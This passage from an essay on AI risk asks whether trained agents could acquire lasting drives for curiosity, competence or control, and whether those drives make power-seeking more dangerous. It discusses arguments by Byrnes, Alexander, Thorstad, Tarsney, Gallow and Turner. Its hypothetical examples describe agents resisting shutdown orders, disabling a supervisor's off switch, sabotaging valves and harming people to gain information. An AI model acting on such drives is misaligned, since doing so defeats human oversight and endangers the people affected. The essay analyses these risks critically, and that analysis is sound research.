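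If training ends when the bonus is removed from the code, the agent keeps valuing the alternative at 0.65 and picks it forever, so the bonus still affects its behavior.

The agent can correct itself if training continues. If each try moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it actually receives, the estimate drops to 0.598 after four tries, and the agent goes back to the known option. It unlearns the lesson quickly because following it reduces the agent's reward.

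But suppose the alternative is also worth 0.60, so the agent loses no reward by exploring it. The estimated value of the alternative starts at 0.75 and sinks towards 0.60 without ever reaching it. The agent therefore keeps picking the alternative, even though training continues and the bonus is long gone.

In real networks, the bonus's influence cannot always be separated from that of the task reward. Designers can estimate future task reward and future bonus separately, as Forbes and colleagues did, and discard the bonus estimate. But in policy-gradient methods, both signals together also train the policy that chooses the actions, and no one can delete the bonus's effect on the policy's weights. Further training may also disturb behaviour that does not reduce task reward, because the same weights affect everything the network does.

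The collapse in Montezuma's Revenge, where agents largely lost their ability to score, shows that a network can lose some of what it learned with a bonus after the bonus is gone. But Forbes and colleagues measured scores, not how often the agents went to unfamiliar rooms. The agents may have stopped exploring, or they may have kept exploring in ways that no longer earned points. Ye and colleagues' language models, however, kept looking for information in tasks where it was useful but not rewarded.

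A designer who wants to remove an agent's preference for exploration therefore has to keep training it after the bonus ends, in environments where unnecessary exploration noticeably reduces reward.

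## Would a lasting drive to explore be more dangerous than exploring as a means?

Training a preference for exploration out of an agent is worth the effort only if an agent that likes exploring is more dangerous than one that explores to get its job done. It probably is, but an agent that explores purely as a means can also do enormous harm.

### Two agents and a leaking valve

Suppose a water company trains two AI agents to find leaks in a simulated network. One of 64 valves leaks, and an agent can find it in six tests by ruling out half the remaining valves each time. The first agent tests valves only to find the leak. The second wants to find the leak too, but also likes learning for its own sake. Each simulation ends when the agent reports the leak, and the tests don't affect any real households, so the two agents behave identically.

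The company then puts both agents to work in a real town, where every test cuts off somebody's water. Each agent runs a test if

$$\Delta T+\beta I>wC,$$

where $\Delta T$ is how much the test should help with the task, $I$ is how many bits of information it provides, and $C$ is the harm to other people. The weights $\beta$ and $w$ set how much the agent cares about learning and about that harm. For the first agent, $\beta$ is zero.

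Suppose a test is worth 2 units to the task and provides one bit of information, and the second agent's $\beta$ is 3. The first agent runs the test if it counts the harm as less than 2 units, and the second if it counts the harm as less than 5. They behave differently only when they count the harm as between 2 and 5 units.

Once the agents have found the leak, $\Delta T$ drops to almost nothing. The first agent may repeat a test to check its answer, and then it stops. The second can still learn how worn the other 63 valves are, or what people do when their taps run dry, and it will keep testing as long as the harm to other people is less than 3 units per bit. Yudkowsky and Soares compare adding a taste for discovery to taking a drug that makes people love opening car doors. The drug would not make them better at buying groceries, and they might keep opening and closing the door without getting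 in.

If someone orders the agents to stop halfway through the search, both have a reason to resist, because an agent that is switched off can't find the leak. The first agent would lose at most the value of the task, say 100 units, and nothing once the task is done. If the second expects to learn another 1,000 bits, it would lose a further 3,000 units by stopping, even after the task is done. For it to obey, its respect for orders would have to outweigh a loss that grows with the time it could otherwise keep running.

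This difference shrinks if the task has no end. An agent told to keep the network free of leaks forever never finishes, whether or not it is curious. If an agent gives no weight to harming people, exploring as a means can be catastrophic even without curiosity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad, a philosopher who is sceptical of such scenarios, quotes an example by Stuart Russell. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person several tumours, because that is the fastest way to test its millions of candidate drugs.

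A designer can limit the harm from an agent that explores only as a means by giving it a narrow task with a clear end. This precaution works less well on an agent that also has a drive to explore.

### Curiosity in a burning house

Byrnes thinks a curiosity drive makes an AI harder to align. In an online discussion, another commenter suggested that an AI sent to save someone from a burning house should be curious enough to consider every option. Byrnes replied that such curiosity affects whether the AI would succeed, whereas he was asking whether it would try to save the person at all. He imagined an AI that cares about his welfare but would also love to know what people say and do when they are on fire, and so feels torn about rescuing him.

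An AI that only wanted to save someone would still look for every way to reach them. Byrnes compares this to reading a mind-numbingly boring book because it will help with something he really wants to do. Curiosity doesn't help him read it, since almost anything else would be more interesting.

The other commenter objected that a fire changes quickly, so an AI without curiosity might overlook a fire hose. Byrnes replied that a chess program does not need an innate drive to protect its queen, because it can learn from experience that losing the queen is usually bad. Similarly, a sufficiently capable AI could notice that it was missing things and start looking more carefully. But Byrnes thinks a curiosity drive is probably essential early in training, so he expects designers to include one despite the risk.

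Curiosity could do damage in the burning house even if the AI cared far more about the person. Suppose each second of delay adds to the danger, which the AI counts as a loss of 1 unit. It values watching at 3 units for the first second, 1.5 for the next and 0.75 for the third. The AI will watch for two seconds and then go in.

### Would a curious AI want people around?

Some people hope that curiosity would make an AI safer. Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" when he introduced his company xAI. He reasoned that humanity is much more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He also preferred this approach to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

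The hope has some basis, because an AI that found people interesting would have at least one reason to keep some of them. Yudkowsky and Soares's imaginary AI that wants only titanium cubes would have no use for people once it could make cubes without them.

But being interesting to an AI would not protect people much. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually come to harm. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Even if human flourishing interested it for a while, it would eventually learn a lot about the subject and move on to something else. It might also learn faster by dissecting a few thousand people and then running simulations than by leaving society intact.

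Yudkowsky and Soares make the same objection in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, another of their online supplements. They write that an artificial superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free people are not an especially efficient way to produce truths. For Musk's hope to come true, leaving people alive and free would have to satisfy the AI's curiosity better than anything else it could do with the same resources.

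The outcome also depends on what the AI has learned to be curious about. Alexander imagines an AI whose designers reward it whenever it acts curious. It uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. An AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system could behave this way, but it might prefer an empty solar system, which it could know completely. An AI that values complexity could also behave this way, but by some definitions random noise is more complex than people. It might then prefer noise to people, as a curious agent can prefer a noisy television to a predictable corridor.

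Yudkowsky and Soares add that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the desires they intend. They cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which had instructions not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, and which called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This shows that an instruction can have unwanted effects, but it doesn't test Musk's idea, because Grok was not an agent with a curiosity drive.

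Alexander considers understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it is not the whole safety plan. He would rather start with an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious and, if it started dissecting people, order it to stop. An AI that was made curious first might not obey the order to stop.

### From curiosity to skill and control

An agent with a drive for competence is rewarded for improving its skills. If it already finds ordinary leaks easily, it might loosen a valve to create one that is harder to find. The reward for each skill runs out as the agent masters it, but the agent can then move on to skills it lacks, which could include getting around people who interfere with its practice. Such a drive could increase the agent's power as a side effect, because the skills remain useful for other purposes.

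A drive for control leads to power more directly. The usual control reward is empowerment, the maximum information, in bits, that the outcome of an agent's next actions could carry about which actions it took. An agent that can reach any of eight places has three bits of empowerment. Suppose a supervisor has an off switch and uses it half the time before the agent arrives, wherever the agent is heading. In those cases the outcome carries no information about what the agent did, so its empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. Disabling the switch would double the agent's empowerment, so it has an incentive to do that whatever its task is and whether or not the supervisor objects to the task.

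A curious agent also has a reason to stay switched on, because it learns nothing while it is off. But curiosity and the desire for control can conflict when people are involved, because someone who behaves unpredictably gives the agent information but reduces its influence over what happens.

An agent can gain power without taking it from anyone else. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Tarsney expects that when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one agent's gain in power will be at least partly another's loss. This applies to the agent with the off switch, which gains control only if the supervisor loses some.

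Evidence that training could produce a general drive for control is limited. The agent that kept collecting useless keys is closer to having such a drive than to being curious, because keys let it open chests and gave it no new information. But it may have learned only to like keys, or merely to pick them up, without a wider interest in control.

### Weak, bounded and easily satisfied drives

A weak drive is much safer in an agent that cares about people than in one that doesn't. If the second leak-finding agent's $\beta$ were 0.01, it would run an extra test only when it counted the harm as less than 0.01 units. But if it gave no weight to harm or to orders, even this preference would keep it testing after the task was done, because nothing would outweigh it.

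A bounded drive can provide only a limited amount of satisfaction. Suppose that everything the agent can learn is worth 10 units to it in total, and that each discovery provides half of the remaining value. After ten discoveries, everything left to learn is worth about 0.01 units, so the agent would have almost no reason to harm anyone or disobey an order for the sake of learning more. A designer could write a reward with this shape, but nobody would have chosen the shape of a drive that arose by itself in training.

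An agent might be able to satisfy some drives harmlessly. Thorstad imagines Dreamland, a large network of states in which an agent can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. The only things that happen there are harmless internal processes such as counting sheep. He invented Dreamland to criticise a theorem about shutdown, but it would also suit an agent that wanted empowerment. With 1,024 states, it would offer ten bits of empowerment one step ahead, compared with three bits in the world with eight places. A television showing static could occupy an agent that wanted surprise.

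Relying on such outlets has two problems. First, an agent that looked far enough ahead might want to protect or expand the computers running its Dreamland before entering it. Second, agents that preferred toys to their work would score badly in training, so the drives most likely to survive would be those that toys did not satisfy.

### What the counter-reply does for instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence claims that agents with different final goals would pursue many of the same means. The counter-reply is that learners with similar limits, trained in similar ways, would end up with some of the same final goals. Both claims could predict the same behaviour. For example, if two agents both try to gain control, one may want it to make cheesecake and the other to make titanium cubes, or both may want control for its own sake.

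Confirming the counter-reply would therefore not confirm instrumental convergence. It could even weaken some of the evidence for it, because an agent that sought control might be acting on a drive for control rather than using it as a means to another goal. The counter-reply does assume a modest form of convergence, since training would be unlikely to reinforce information-seeking or control unless they helped with many of the training tasks, though they would not have to help with most possible goals.

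Thorstad divides the usual argument about power into three claims of increasing strength. A learned drive for control would support them to different degrees:

| Claim | What it needs | What a drive for control would add |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization: power would help with many goals in many situations | Evidence that power is useful | Nothing |
| Goal Pursuit: many agents would be likely to pursue power | A reason to expect them to accept the costs and risks | A reason to pursue power even when no other goal requires it |
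| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity | A reason to expect that nothing else they value would stop them | Little, unless the drive is strong and has no low limit |

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow argues that an agent won't necessarily be likely to pursue something just because it would help with its goals. Being a billionaire might help him with his own goals, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because he values the money less than the time it would take to get it. He also imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. She has no reason to gather resources or improve her mind, because doing so would delay the milk. If training had also given her a desire for control itself, she might gather resources despite the delay.

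Gallow's main concern is the second claim itself, which he tests by supposing that Sia's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. He finds only three general biases:

- towards acts that leave less to chance;
- towards keeping her present desires, at least in many decisions;
- towards acts that allow more choices later.

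The third bias can be large. Suppose Sia can take one prize today or wait and choose from four others, and each of the five is equally likely to be her favourite. She then has an 80 per cent chance of waiting. But a bias towards having more choices doesn't always favour staying alive. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Other things being equal, she is more likely to play, because most of her possible plans begin with playing.

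*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, argues for convergence by counting possible goals. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room and settle in one of two places. Shutdown comes first in only two of the six possible rankings of these three outcomes. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends the approach to non-optimal agents, including some that learn from their environment. Bounded learners might therefore tend to seek power as a means, even without a drive.

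Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that we learn little about any actual agent by counting possible goals. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and adding blackmail and murder to his options wouldn't make him much more likely to harm her. He also objects that power-seeking theorems make few assumptions about designers, although people need to know what is likely given the choices designers will actually make.

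The counter-reply provides the required assumptions about how agents learn. It also gives a reason to doubt that an aversion to seeking power is as likely as an attraction to it, which Tarsney finds a natural assumption for someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences. If gaining control repeatedly led to reward in training, attraction would be more likely. But training could also favour aversion. Designers might penalise attempts to gain power, and one of Sorg and colleagues' simulated birds did best with a strong dislike of places it could not predict.

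An agent with a drive for control could also choose differently from one that wanted power as a means. Tarsney gives an example that works with any number of possible outcomes. With ten, the agent can either rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the probability of one outcome to 25 per cent, leaving the other nine at about 8.3 per cent each.

| Agent | Result of ruling one outcome out | Result of making one more likely |
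|---|---|---|
| Satisfied by any outcome but one | 100% chance of satisfaction | 91.7% chance of satisfaction |
| Satisfied by only one outcome | 11.1% chance of satisfaction | 25% chance of satisfaction |
| Wants only empowerment | 0.152 bits | 0.133 bits |

Which option gives an agent more useful power depends on how easily the agent is satisfied. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. Empowerment gives such a ranking, so an agent driven to seek empowerment would sometimes pursue the wrong sort of power for its other goals.

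The difference matters less near absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because such power would serve almost any goal. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict more about agents with a good chance of getting close to it than about agents in a world like today's, where nobody can get close and trying is risky. A drive could make an agent seek small amounts of control in either world.

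The counter-reply still needs a reason why an agent would pursue control or knowledge to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. He thinks advanced AI would probably have similar scruples. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

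This is good evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do during a task. Most of the search agents that Zhang and colleagues tested kept using a broken tool even though copies of them judged its results useless when asked. An agent with a drive to explore might likewise give the right answer about the burning house when asked, but still stop to watch it during a task.
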